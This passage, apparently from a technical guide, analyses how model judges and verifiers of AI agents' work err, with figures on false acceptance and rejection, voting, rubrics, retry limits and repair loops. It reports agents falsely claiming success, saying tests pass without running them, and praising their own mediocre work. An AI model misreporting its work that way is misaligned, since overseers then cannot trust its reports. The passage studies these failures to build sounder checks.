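The strict judge accepts twice as many wrong results when it favours its own work, but the lenient judge accepts far more even though it is unbiased. A developer choosing a judge can therefore collect wrong results from the agent that will run in the loop and count how many each candidate accepts. This count is more useful than the HSPP ratio, which the developer doesn't need, because it includes the effects of self-preference, shared misunderstandings and general leniency, all of which end the loop too early.

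The developer should do the same with correct results. Qwen3 235B accepted only 6.3 percent of its own failed tests, but just 65 percent of its verdicts on LiveCodeBench were right. Based on the published counts, it must have rejected about 45 percent of the tests that the code passed. An agent with this judge would often keep changing code that already worked.

None of these experiments had an agent review the record of its own run. The judges saw a finished answer or program, usually in a fresh context. In Codex, the working model decides whether its goal is complete in the same conversation where it did the work, so it can still see its earlier reasoning. Seeing the arguments that led to a mistake might strengthen the bias, but seeing failed commands and error messages might weaken it. These experiments don't show which effect is larger. The answer matters little for criteria that a program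 can check. GPT-5 accepted 128 of its own failed tests when it judged by reading the code, and running the tests would have caught them all.

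## Designing a separate model judge

When no program can check a success criterion, such as whether a web page is easy to use, a person or a model has to judge it. A developer who uses a model has to decide which model to use, what it reads, whether it can use tools, what form its verdict takes, how many judges vote, and what to tell the worker (the agent that did the work) about the verdict.

### The evaluators behind the two goal commands

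The small model that evaluates goals in Claude Code is Anthropic's Haiku by default. After reading the conversation, it returns one of three verdicts with a short reason:

- **Not yet met:** Claude Code starts another turn, and the working model receives the reason as guidance.
- **Met:** Claude Code clears the goal and records it as achieved.
- **Impossible:** Claude Code clears the goal and records it as failed, along with the reason.

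The evaluator has no tools, so if the worker writes "all tests pass" without running them, the only warning sign is the lack of test output in the conversation. A user can choose a stronger evaluator, but the setting also changes the model Claude Code uses for other background jobs, such as summarising conversations.

Codex lets the working model decide whether the task is complete. According to OpenAI, the prompt that starts each further turn requires the model to audit its work before finishing by comparing the objective with evidence such as changed files, test results and benchmark output. The model can collect this evidence itself by opening files or rerunning tests. OpenAI's guide says that completion depends on the evidence, but it describes no second model that reviews the audit and no program that blocks an unsupported claim of completion.

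| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A second, smaller model | The model that did the work |
| What it can see | The condition and the conversation | The conversation, plus anything it opens |
| Can it run a check? | No | Yes |
| What happens if the goal isn't met | The worker gets a short reason | The worker chooses its next step |

Claude Code uses an evaluator that didn't do the work, but the evaluator depends on what the worker has shown. Codex judges its own work, though it can look at the files. Neither company's guide to the command gives an error rate.

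Osmani (2026), in *Practical Loop Engineering*, warns against treating Claude Code's evaluator as a reviewer, because it only checks the conversation against the rules the user stated. For example, a worker agent may conclude that a page is fast after measuring it only on a desktop computer, when the user cares about phones. If the goal doesn't mention phones, the evaluator has no basis for rejecting that conclusion. Osmani has a separate agent verify each change.

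### How often judges are wrong about agents' work

In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) tested judges on patches from 35 versions of a simple coding agent. Each version had attempted 250 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems in open-source Python projects. The judges saw the issue and the patch but not the tests used to check their verdicts. Li also tested judges on conversations from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, and reanalysed AgentRewardBench, a 2025 collection of web agent runs labelled by experts. *VeriCUA* (2026) tested judges on agents that operate phone apps and desktop programs.

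| Work | Judge | Wrong results accepted | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python patches | GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 22.2% |
| Python patches | GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 13.1% |
| Python patches | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 9.6% |
| Customer service | GPT-6 Sol | 7% | 79% |
| Customer service | GPT-5 mini | 57% | 19% |
| Web tasks | Average of 15 judges | 13–22% | 20–23% |
| Phone apps | A model that reads images | 15.4% | 30.3% |
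| Desktop programs | A model that reads images | 27.9% | 25.0% |

The figures for patches are medians across the 35 versions. One of the 15 judges of web tasks is a rule-based program. The ranges for web tasks depend on whether another agent had solved the same task.

GPT-6 Sol was lenient with patches and extremely strict with conversations, so a judge's error rate on one kind of work is a poor guide to its error rate on another. Code is also especially hard to judge by reading a patch without running it.

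The tests could be wrong too. Li gave GPT-5.5 the maintainers' fix and asked it to review 175 patches that had failed the tests but that most judges had accepted. It rated 23 percent of them as correct. Allowing for such mistakes in the tests lowered the judges' average false acceptance rates by only 2 to 4 percentage points.

### Same model or a different one

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that using a different model as the judge helps only if its errors differ from the worker's. If the worker and the judge both rely on the same outdated web page, they will agree on a wrong answer.

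A fixed judge can also become less reliable as the worker improves. Li compared failed patches for the same issues and found that judges accepted those from the more successful half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the other half. The same pattern appeared across eight versions of OpenHands, another coding agent. Li observed only a correlation and doesn't claim to know the cause, though better agents presumably make subtler mistakes. The finding is a reason to be cautious about pairing a strong worker with a small judge.

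The evidence conflicts on whether a stronger model improves a judge more than a better design does. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested six judging methods with five models on 931 human-labelled runs of phone agents. Among the four better methods, the choice of model explained 49 percent of the variation in accuracy, and the choice of method only 11 percent. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), by contrast, attributes most of its verifier's gains to design. It reports that the verifier accepted almost no failed runs, while two older designs accepted at least 22 and 45 percent. Giving the older designs the same model helped only modestly.

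These results are compatible if a stronger model can't make up for a poor design. When Wang, Gu and colleagues included the two weakest methods, the choice of method explained more of the variation than the choice of model. One of these methods showed the judge only the final screen, so no model could use evidence from earlier in the run.

### Fresh or shared context

A judge that starts with a fresh context doesn't see the worker's reasoning or confident claims. The evidence that this reduces false acceptance is weak, at least for short messages. Li tested judges on 2,100 combinations of agent and issue. Each judge was given the patch alone, the patch with the agent's own final message, and the patch with the same agent's message about a different issue. Adding the agent's own message changed the false acceptance rate by −1.5 percentage points for Gemini 3.5 Flash, −0.5 for GPT-5 mini and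 +0.6 for GPT-6 Sol. None of these changes is statistically significant, and the results suggest that an average increase of more than about 3.5 points is unlikely.

In the phone study, showing the judge the worker's reasoning made no difference for Qwen2.5-VL and raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy by 1.7 points. Both experiments gave the judge the worker's words in a fresh context, so neither tested a judge that continues the worker's conversation, as Codex does.

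Rajasekaran (2026) reports in *Harness design for long-running application development* that agents at Anthropic confidently praised their own mediocre work, and that making a separate judge sceptical was much easier than making the worker critical of itself. A developer can revise a separate judge's instructions without changing how the worker behaves.

### Reading the transcript or using tools

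A judge without tools can't confirm that a file contains what the worker says it does. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much tools help a judge, using 516 runs on 155 tasks involving web research, files, databases and office programs. For tasks that changed an environment, they rebuilt its final state so that the judge could inspect it.

The measure of accuracy was the F1 score, which combines the share of accepted results that are correct with the share of correct results that the judge accepts. A perfect judge scores 100.

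| Judge | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning effort | 59.0 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.5 | 77.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.1 | not tested |

With tools, DeepSeek scored higher than the best model without them. Tools helped most on presentations, raising scores by 31 points for GPT-5 mini and 25 for DeepSeek. Allowing more rounds of tool use also helped. More reasoning helped less reliably, as GPT-5 mini scored 76.0 at medium effort and 73.8 at high.

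The F1 score doesn't show whether false acceptances or false rejections fell. *VeriCUA* reports both rates for a verifier that explores the application before writing its checks and may decline to decide. On desktop programs, it accepted 13.9 percent of wrong results, half as many as the judge that read images, but rejected 28.7 percent of correct ones, slightly more than that judge. It reached a decision on 78 percent of the runs and was right in 88.7 percent of those. A harness can send the undecided runs to a person or treat them as rejections, which adds no false acceptances but may make the worker continue after the task is finished.

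A judge with tools can also damage the work, so it should inspect a copy or have read-only access. If the judge can't have tools, the harness designer should choose carefully what to show it. In the phone study, GPT-5 mini was right 91.2 percent of the time when it judged from 16 screenshots taken across the run, and 86.6 percent when it judged from 192 much smaller ones at roughly the same cost.

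### One verdict or a rubric

A judge that gives only a single overall verdict can overlook a requirement or reject work for a reason the developer didn't intend. The second problem helps explain why GPT-6 Sol rejected 79 percent of the successful customer service conversations. Li asked it whether the agent had followed the policy, which forbids calling a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn. τ-bench ignores this rule when scoring a run. GPT-6 Sol rejected 350 successful conversations by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which broke the rule constantly, and cited the rule in 31.7 percent of those rejections. It never cited the rule when rejecting GPT-4o's successful conversations.

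GPT-6 Sol may have been right about the policy, but its verdicts made GPT-4o look 17.8 points better than Claude on the retail tasks, when GPT-4o was 9.0 points worse by the benchmark's own measure. A rubric that listed the policy and the outcome separately would have revealed the disagreement. The developer could then have decided whether breaking this rule should block completion.

Rubrics don't always make judges more accurate. One method in the phone study has a model divide the task into required states and then checks each one. For all five models, this method was 3 to 13 points less accurate than a simple overall verdict. The two methods also show the judge different screenshots, so the rubric may not be the only cause.

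Small errors also accumulate in a long rubric if every item must pass. A judge that wrongly rejects 2 percent of satisfied items would fail a correct result with 20 items 33 percent of the time, if the errors are independent. Similarly, in *OpenComputer* (2026), a model judge agreed with people on 92.2 percent of checklist items but on only 95 of 120 tasks (79 percent). A rubric should therefore include only requirements whose failure would justify another attempt.

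### One judge or several

Having several judges vote can correct mistakes that one judge makes occasionally, but not mistakes that the judges share. The error rates also depend on the voting rule. Suppose that each of two judges accepts 20 percent of wrong results and rejects 10 percent of correct ones, and that their errors are independent. If both judges must accept a result, the pair accepts 4 percent of wrong results and rejects 19 percent of correct ones. If one acceptance is enough, the pair accepts 36 percent of wrong results and rejects 1 percent of correct ones.

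| Rule | Wrong results accepted | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 20% | 10% |
| Both must accept | 4% | 19% |
| Either may accept | 36% | 1% |

If two judges make exactly the same errors, adding the second never changes the result. Real pairs share some errors but not all. When both must accept the work, the harness can save money by calling the second judge only after the first has accepted.

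Li measured the error in judges' estimates of the difference between two agents' success rates. On τ-bench, where some judges favoured one agent and some the other, requiring three of four judges to accept a result reduced the error to 2.7 percentage points on airline tasks and 0.5 on retail tasks. On Python patches, a majority vote of three judges was off by 4.3 points on average, but two of the three were more accurate alone, at 2.9 and 3.3 points.

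### What the worker gets back

A verdict without an explanation can stop a bad result from passing, but it gives the worker no information about what to fix. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) tested this on retail tasks with a verifier that only changed which finished runs the harness accepted. With the verifier, 21.0 percent of runs wrongly ended as complete, compared with 58.3 percent without it. The agents solved almost the same share of tasks, 40.2 percent with the verifier and 37.9 percent without it.

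More detailed feedback may raise the success rate. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a system that breaks the worker's result into claims, works out what each claim requires, runs checks and records the evidence, including anything it couldn't resolve. The system raised success on three benchmarks when used inside a worker's loop. In one case, the benchmark had passed a program that violated the task's stated acceptance condition, and the system kept an input that demonstrated the fault.

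For the CSV importer, useful feedback would name the requirement that failed, include a file that triggers the fault and show the output. "03/04/2026 became 4 March in row 12, but this user's files put the day first" is more useful than "Date handling needs work", which would leave the worker guessing.

### Anthropic's harness of March 2026

Rajasekaran's harness combines several of these choices. A user writes one to four sentences, and three agents build an application from them:

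1. The planner expands the request into a full product specification.
2. The generator picks one feature and proposes what it will build and how to test it. The evaluator reviews the proposal, and the two revise it until they agree. This happens before the generator writes any code.
3. The generator builds the feature.
4. The evaluator opens the running application in a browser through Playwright, a tool for controlling browsers. It clicks through the pages and also tests the database and the programming interface.
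5. It grades the work on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade is below its threshold, the work fails and the generator receives a list of faults.

The agreed tests were detailed. The part of the work that covered a game's level editor had 27 criteria.

Anthropic compared this harness with a single agent by asking each to build a program for making retro video games. Both used Claude Opus 4.5. A later version of the harness used Opus 4.6 to build a music production program, but Anthropic did not run a single agent for comparison.

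| Run | Time | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, game maker | 20 minutes | $9 | The editors opened, but the game didn't respond to input |
| Full harness, game maker | 6 hours | $200 | A playable game with faults in its physics and levels |
| Simpler harness, music program | About 4 hours | $124 | A working program with basic features |

The evaluator was too lenient at first. It found real faults but dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. It also tested only the obvious features. Rajasekaran read its logs to find verdicts he disagreed with, then rewrote its instructions. The grading seemed reasonable only after several rounds of this, and the evaluator still missed faults in deeply nested features.

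The criteria also influenced the work directly. In an earlier web design experiment, the phrase "museum quality" in the criteria made the designs look more alike. Scores generally rose over 5 to 15 rounds, but Rajasekaran sometimes preferred a design from the middle of a run to the last one.

With Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran stopped dividing the work into single features and had the evaluator review the application only at the end of a build. The evaluator was no longer needed for tasks that the stronger model could do reliably alone, but it still helped on harder parts. In the music program, it found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and in the next round it found that the record button didn't capture sound.

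These are one developer's case studies, with one reported run per arrangement and no independent scoring. In the game comparison, the planner also turned the request into 16 features, so the two runs attempted different products, and the harness cost about 22 times as much to run. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from the evaluator, or whether a single agent with a $200 budget would have done as well. The account of the evaluator's early leniency is more useful, because developers can check any judge for the same fault.

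### Validating a judge on 100 runs

A developer can measure a judge's errors before trusting it to end a loop:

1. Collect 100 results that the worker submitted as finished, chosen at random and from different tasks.
2. Determine which are correct, using hidden tests or a person who hasn't seen the judge's verdicts.
3. Run the judge once on each result, with the same instructions and tools that it will have in the loop.
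4. Calculate its false acceptance and false rejection rates.

Suppose that 40 of the 100 results are wrong, and the judge accepts 4 of them. It also rejects 6 of the 60 correct ones. Both error rates are 10 percent, but with so few results the true rates could be quite different. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, gives a plausible range. If *p* is the measured rate and *n* the number of wrong results, the 95 percent interval for the false acceptance rate is:

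(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

| Wrong results in the sample | Accepted by the judge | Measured rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10% | 2–40% |
| 40 | 4 | 10% | 4–23% |
| 100 | 10 | 10% | 6–17% |
| 40 | 0 | 0% | 0–9% |

The interval depends on how many of the 100 results are wrong. If the worker is right 90 percent of the time, only about ten will be wrong, and the developer would need about 400 results to find 40 wrong ones. Several attempts at the same task give less information than the same number of attempts at different tasks, because attempts at the same task tend to fail in the same way.

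The probability that a submission is wrong and still passes is the share of wrong submissions multiplied by the false acceptance rate, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* sets out. Here that is 40 percent times 10 percent, or 4 percent. Of the submissions this judge accepts, 7 percent are wrong, the same share as for the strict, unbiased judge in the earlier example. At the upper end of the interval, that share would be 15 percent. A developer who can tolerate at most 10 percent should therefore collect more labelled results or improve the judge before using it.

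A good way to improve the judge is to read its mistakes and rewrite its instructions, as Rajasekaran did. But the developer then needs to do the final measurement on new results, because the revised instructions may correct only the mistakes already found.

A judge needs to be validated again for each new version of the worker. Li found that GPT-6 Sol accepted from 2 to 69 percent of failed patches, depending on which agent wrote them. Li also used a judge's error rates on an old version of an agent to correct the judge's scores for the next version. This made the estimated difference between the versions less accurate in 59 of 60 comparisons and raised the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

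The judge's verdicts also vary from one run to the next. When Li had judges review 100 of the patches again, they gave the same verdict as before on 86 to 91 of them.

### When a program should overrule the judge

A program should decide any condition it can measure directly. In *OpenComputer*, a hand-written program and a model judge graded the same 120 runs of agents using computer software. The program agreed with people on 113 runs, and the judge agreed with them on 95. Some failed runs looked correct on the screen, but the program read the exact state of the application.

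If a harness uses both, it needs a rule for each kind of disagreement.

| Program | Judge | What the harness should do |
|---|---|---|
| Fail | Pass | Continue, and show the worker the program's output |
| Pass | Fail, on a condition that the program measures directly | Follow the program |
| Pass | Fail, on something the program doesn't cover | Send the judge's evidence to the worker, or ask a person |
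| Could not be run | Pass or fail | Retry or repair the program, and don't accept the result yet |

Suppose the CSV importer passes its tests, but the judge reports that it drops rows with accented names. The tests don't cover this, so passing them doesn't show that the judge is wrong. The harness can prompt the judge for a small file that reproduces the problem and run the importer on it. If rows disappear, the file becomes a new test, and otherwise the harness can dismiss the objection.

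The program also needs testing, particularly if a model wrote it. In *VerifierBench* (2026), 19 models wrote programs to check agents' work. Depending on the model, these programs accepted 4 to 21 percent of invalid solutions and rejected 30 to 79 percent of valid ones. If such a program could overrule the judge, many agents would keep working on tasks they had already finished. The developer can run the program on the same 100 labelled results and give it priority only on the conditions where it makes fewer mistakes than the judge.

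Simple statistical classifiers can help a harness choose which runs a person should review. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) trained classifiers on the words in agents' transcripts to find false claims of success. For the same number of runs sent to human review, the classifiers found four to eight times as many false claims as the best model judge. They recognise wording that often accompanies failure but don't check the result itself, so a harness shouldn't use them to overrule a verdict.

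## What repeated attempts do when the check makes mistakes

Even a carefully validated judge or test suite makes some mistakes, and each rejection in a loop leads to another check that could be wrong. If the agent starts afresh after a rejection, a false rejection only wastes an attempt, but a wrong result may eventually pass. If the agent instead repairs the rejected result, a false rejection can also lead it to damage correct work.

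### Fresh attempts

Suppose each attempt is correct with probability *p*, the check has a false acceptance rate *f* and a false rejection rate *r*, and the loop stops at the first attempt the check accepts.

1. An attempt is correct and passes with probability *p*(1 − *r*).
2. An attempt is wrong and passes with probability (1 − *p*)*f*.
3. The chance that an attempt passes is the sum, *s* = *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*f*.
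4. The chance that an accepted result is correct is *p*(1 − *r*)/*s*.
5. Without a limit, the loop needs 1/*s* attempts on average.

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, derive the last two formulas for a model that keeps answering until a verifier accepts. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, prove a version that also covers checks that err more often on some candidates than on others. The table assumes a check that accepts 5 percent of wrong results and rejects 10 percent of correct ones.

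| Chance that an attempt is correct | Chance that an accepted result is correct | Average attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 2.1 |
| 20% | 82% | 4.5 |
| 10% | 67% | 7.4 |
| 5% | 49% | 10.8 |
| 1% | 15% | 17.1 |
| 0% | 0% | 20.0 |

Results that pass the same check are therefore usually correct on easy tasks but mostly wrong on very hard ones. When an agent succeeds once in a hundred attempts, 85 percent of the results that pass are wrong.

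The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula for correctness. On one task with fixed rates, a pass on the twentieth attempt is as trustworthy as a pass on the first. More attempts only raise the chance that something passes, which is 1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ after *N* attempts. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, multiplies the two to get the chance that the loop delivers a correct result:

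*p*(1 − *r*)/*s* × (1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ)

The second factor approaches 1 as *N* grows, so the product can't exceed the first factor, however large *N* is. For the task with a 20 percent success rate, this limit is 82 percent.

If the task is impossible, *p* is zero and every pass is a false acceptance. With a 5 percent false acceptance rate, the chance that a wrong result passes is 23 percent within five attempts, 40 percent within ten, and 64 percent (1 − 0.95²⁰) within twenty. An overnight run of up to fifty attempts would end in a false success 92 percent of the time.

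### Why a late pass is weaker evidence

A developer doesn't know in advance how hard each task is, but a pass that comes only after several failures suggests that the task is hard. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, model this with easy and hard tasks, using values set to match Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. In their model, 58 percent of the tasks are easy. Llama solves an easy task with probability 0.87 per attempt and a hard one with probability 0.13. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones.

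Easy tasks usually pass on the first attempt, so most of the tasks left after a rejection are hard. The figures below are calculated from those values.

| Attempt | Chance that the task is easy | Correct and passes | Wrong and passes | Share of passes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 56% | 11% | 16% |
| 2 | 17% | 26% | 19% | 42% |
| 3 | 3% | 15% | 21% | 58% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 13% | 22% | 62% |

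From the third attempt on, a program that passes the check is more likely to be wrong than right. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the loop should stop after two attempts, even if attempts use no resources.

Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern in real programs. They generated at least 200 programs per task and model, used HumanEval's original tests as the check, and used HumanEval+'s much larger test set to determine which accepted programs were correct. They then varied the penalty for a wrong program. When the penalty was four times the benefit of a correct program, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models shown. At higher penalties, the best limit was sometimes zero, meaning that the developer should not use the model for the task.

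The limit on attempts depends on the model. False acceptances rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for the Code Llama family, which therefore had a higher limit. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. Their check never rejected a correct solution, and the tasks were short functions, so the exact limits don't carry over to a large codebase.

The ceiling also prevents a weak model from matching a strong one by retrying if the weak model's accepted programs are correct less often than the strong model's first attempts. Stroebl and colleagues found several models that could not match GPT-4o for this reason.

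Iyengar reports that tests accept a larger share of a strong model's wrong programs. On HumanEval, they accepted 1.5 percent of Vicuna-7B's wrong programs and 31 percent of GPT-4o's. This finding and the earlier one seem to conflict, but both can hold because a strong model writes few wrong programs. If Vicuna solved 10 percent of tasks and GPT-4o solved 90 percent, about 12 percent of Vicuna's accepted programs would be wrong but only 3 percent of GPT-4o's.

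Results from current coding agents also suggest caution about a pass that follows a failure. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents add features to a program in stages and write their own tests, and their work is then checked with hidden tests. Among stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing, 28.7 percent failed the hidden tests when the previous stage had succeeded, compared with 75.5 percent when it had failed. These stages aren't retries, and much of the difference may come from old faults that the agents never noticed. Still, a harness that checks only the latest test result would treat both cases alike.

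### When errors are correlated

The 64 percent figure assumes that each wrong attempt has an independent 5 percent chance of passing. A check can also average 5 percent in other ways. The table shows how often an impossible task passes in three cases.

| Where the 5 percent comes from | Within 1 attempt | Within 5 attempts | Within 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each wrong result has a separate 5% chance | 5% | 23% | 64% |
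| The rate is 10% on half the tasks and zero on the rest | 5% | 20% | 44% |
| The check accepts anything on 5% of tasks and nothing wrong on the rest | 5% | 5% | 5% |

When a check's errors are correlated across attempts at the same task, retrying alone is less likely to get a wrong result accepted. But lowering the limit on attempts then gives little protection, because wrong results pass on the first attempt at tasks where the check is broken. The developer has to repair the check for those tasks.

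An agent's failures are correlated too. On average, Llama-3-8B solved a problem from MATH, a set of competition problems, in 27 percent of attempts. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96 percent of them. From the measured rates, Iyengar calculates that ten attempts would solve only 61 percent, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B tend to fail on the same problems, so mixing the two models raised success by 1.6 percentage points instead of the 5 expected if their failures were independent.

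Asking for a second opinion on the same result has a similar limit. Iyengar used the verdicts of eight model judges on answers to MATH-500, a smaller set of such problems, and found that a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. A majority vote over nine calls accepted 95.5 percent of correct answers, up from 93.1 percent with one call to a random judge, but it also accepted 53.4 percent of wrong answers, up from 50.7 percent. Extra calls lower the ceiling on a task when they increase false acceptances by a larger factor than correct ones. Overall, they made almost no difference on MATH-500. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the judges shared fewer mistakes, and nine calls raised the share of correct submissions by 4.8 points when the model made 64 attempts.

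### Repairing one candidate

After a rejection, many agents edit the rejected result instead of starting again, so each attempt starts with what was right and wrong in the last one. In *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) use four error rates to describe such a loop, two for the check and two for the repairs.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *ρ*₀ | The check accepts a wrong result (false acceptance) |
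| *ρ*₁ | The check rejects a correct result (false rejection) |
| *α* | A repair turns a wrong result into a correct one |
| *β* | A repair turns a correct result into a wrong one |

Strictly, *α* is a success rate, but 1 − *α* is the chance that a repair fails to fix a wrong result.

Suppose that a share *Q* of results is correct and the agent repairs all of them once. Of the correct results, a share 1 − *β* stays correct. Of the wrong ones, a share *α* becomes correct. The new share is

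*Q*′ = *Q*(1 − *β*) + (1 − *Q*)*α*

The share stops changing when the gains equal the losses, (1 − *Q*)*α* = *Qβ*, which gives *Q* = *α*/(*α* + *β*). With *α* = 0.3 and *β* = 0.1, this is 0.3/0.4, or 75 percent. Each round here removes 40 percent of the remaining distance to that level, whether the share starts above or below it.

| Repairs | Starting at 40% correct | Starting at 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
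| 0 | 40% | 90% |
| 1 | 54% | 84% |
| 2 | 62% | 80% |
| 3 | 67% | 78% |
| 5 | 72% | 76% |

The same repairs improve a weak set of results and make a strong one worse. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives the same recursion for a model that repeatedly revises its answer to a single question. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) also measures the two repair rates separately, and cites work by Liu and Meng that does so for proprietary models. With the counts Stav and colleagues published for Claude Haiku 4.5, the formula gives a level of 100 percent on the logic puzzles, where the model broke no correct answers, and about 14 percent on the expert exam.

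The table assumes that the agent repairs every result, including those the check accepts. Repairing only the results that a good check rejects is much safer. Suppose the check rejects 10 percent of the correct results and 95 percent of the wrong ones. One round of repair then breaks 1 percent of the correct results and fixes 28.5 percent of the wrong ones. A set that is 90 percent correct would rise to 92 percent, whereas repairing every result would lower it to 84 percent.

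### Deciding whether to repair again

For a single result, the harness doesn't know *Q*, but it can estimate the chance *b* that the result is correct. One more repair changes that chance by

(1 − *b*)*α* − *bβ*

Repair is worthwhile when this is positive, that is, when *b* is below *α*/(*α* + *β*). Wu and colleagues use this break-even belief as their stopping threshold. Their rule doesn't account for the resources a repair uses or for anything beyond the next round.

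The check's two error rates don't change the break-even point, but the harness needs them to estimate *b*. It asks a model judge for several votes and combines them with Bayes' rule. Suppose each vote wrongly accepts 40 percent of wrong results and wrongly rejects 20 percent of correct ones, and that 60 percent of first results are correct. If *k* of eight votes accept, then

*b* = 0.6 × 0.8ᵏ × 0.2⁸⁻ᵏ / (0.6 × 0.8ᵏ × 0.2⁸⁻ᵏ + 0.4 × 0.4ᵏ × 0.6⁸⁻ᵏ)

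| Votes to accept, out of 8 | Chance that the result is correct | Action when *α* = 0.3 and *β* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 23% | Repair |
| 5 | 64% | Repair |
| 6 | 91% | Stop |

A simple majority rule would have stopped at five votes. If repairs were riskier, with *α* = 0.1 and *β* = 0.3, the break-even belief would be 25 percent and stopping at five would be right. The calculation assumes the votes are independent. If the judge tends to repeat its mistakes, six votes are weaker evidence than the table suggests.

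### A stress test and a favourable setting

Wu and colleagues tested the rule on 500 school maths problems from GSM8K. One small model, Qwen2.5-3B, wrote the solutions, judged them and repaired them. They deliberately gave the repairer a corrupted copy of each problem, while the judge saw the original. On one problem, the model's solution gave the correct answer, $75, but only four of the judge's eight votes accepted it. The repairer's copy said "every 17 minutes" instead of "every 10 minutes", so the repairer changed the answer to $40. The judge then accepted this wrong answer with six votes.

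| Rule | Final answers that are correct | Average repairs |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 70.0% | 0 |
| Stop when a majority of votes accept | 69.0% | 0.92 |
| Five repairs, whatever the votes | 11.6% | 5 |
| Break-even rule | 72.2% | 0.72 |

The paper's headline gain of 60.6 percentage points is the rule's advantage over five forced repairs, which few developers would choose when the check has already passed the result. The gain is 3.2 points over the majority rule, which is closer to an ordinary loop. It is 2.2 points over no repair, with a 95 percent interval from −0.4 to +4.8, so the test doesn't clearly show that repairing was better than submitting the first answer.

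The result also shows a weakness in the four-rate model, which assumes that the rates stay the same in every round. The first round of repairs fixed 32 percent of wrong answers and broke 79 percent of correct ones. At those rates, the share of correct answers would have settled near 29 percent. It fell to 11.6 percent, so later repairs must have done worse than the first.

With the same model and an uncorrupted copy of the problem, five rounds of repair raised the share of correct answers from 74.0 to 87.5 percent. The first round fixed 42 percent of wrong answers and broke 2 percent of correct ones. At those rates, a repair improves the expected result only if the answer is less than 95 percent likely to be correct. The stopping rule reached 84.5 percent, three points lower than five rounds, because it stopped too soon. The fifth round fixed only about 3 percent of the remaining wrong answers,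 presumably because earlier rounds had already fixed the easy mistakes.

Both sets of results come from one model with 3 billion parameters, far smaller than the models in current coding agents, and real repairers don't usually receive a falsified task. The size of the damage is therefore weak evidence of how much today's agents would do, though the risk isn't confined to small models. Jarmak cites an analysis by Mehta of 1,750 coding-agent runs in which most of the four models tested also changed code that was already correct.

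### Keeping the best candidate

The break-even rule fails if the harness uses wrong estimates of the check's error rates. With Llama-3-8B, the judge accepted 36 percent of wrong answers and 39 percent of correct ones, so its votes carried almost no information. Wu and colleagues estimated the error rates from the pattern of votes, without labelled answers. They estimated that the judge rejected 8 percent of correct answers, but it actually rejected 61 percent. A rejection therefore looked like strong evidence of a mistake, and the rule sent correct answers for repair. The share of correct answers fell from 80.3 to 22.3 percent.

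Their fallback doesn't need those estimates:

1. The harness stores the first result as the best so far, along with its number of votes.
2. After each repair, it collects eight votes on the new result.
3. The new result replaces the stored one only if it has at least five more votes.
4. When the loop ends, the harness submits the stored result, even if the agent made later versions.

With eight votes, a stored result that has four or more can never be replaced. For the Llama judge, the chance that a wrong result replaces a correct one is about 0.6 percent per round, if the votes are independent.

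| Setting | No repair | Five forced repairs | Break-even rule | Keep the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, correct copy | 74.0% | 87.5% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, corrupted copy | 70.0% | 11.6% | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| Mistral-7B, corrupted copy | 50.7% | 4.7% | 46.3% | 48.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, corrupted copy | 80.3% | 5.7% | 22.3% | 79.3% |

In the Llama test, most of the benefit comes from the margin. Simply submitting the answer with the most votes scored 45 points lower. But the fallback mostly protects the first result rather than improving it. It lost 6.5 points where repair worked well, and with Mistral it did slightly worse than no repair. Wu and colleagues also chose the margin of five by replaying the same runs they report results on, so another value might work better on new tasks.

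Running a deterministic test suite several times and taking a majority vote doesn't help, because the suite returns the same result every time. The harness can instead compare other evidence, as the importer loop does with failing tests and loading times.

### Choosing an attempt limit

The earlier calculation of an attempt limit assumed a perfect check. The next table uses the same 100 tasks, 80 of which can be solved with probability 0.4 on each fresh attempt, but with the check that accepts 5 percent of wrong results and rejects 10 percent of correct ones.

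| Limit on attempts | Correct results accepted | Wrong results accepted | Nothing accepted | Share of passes on the last attempt that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 3 | 68 | 11% |
| 3 | 57 | 8 | 35 | 14% |
| 5 | 68 | 10 | 22 | 22% |
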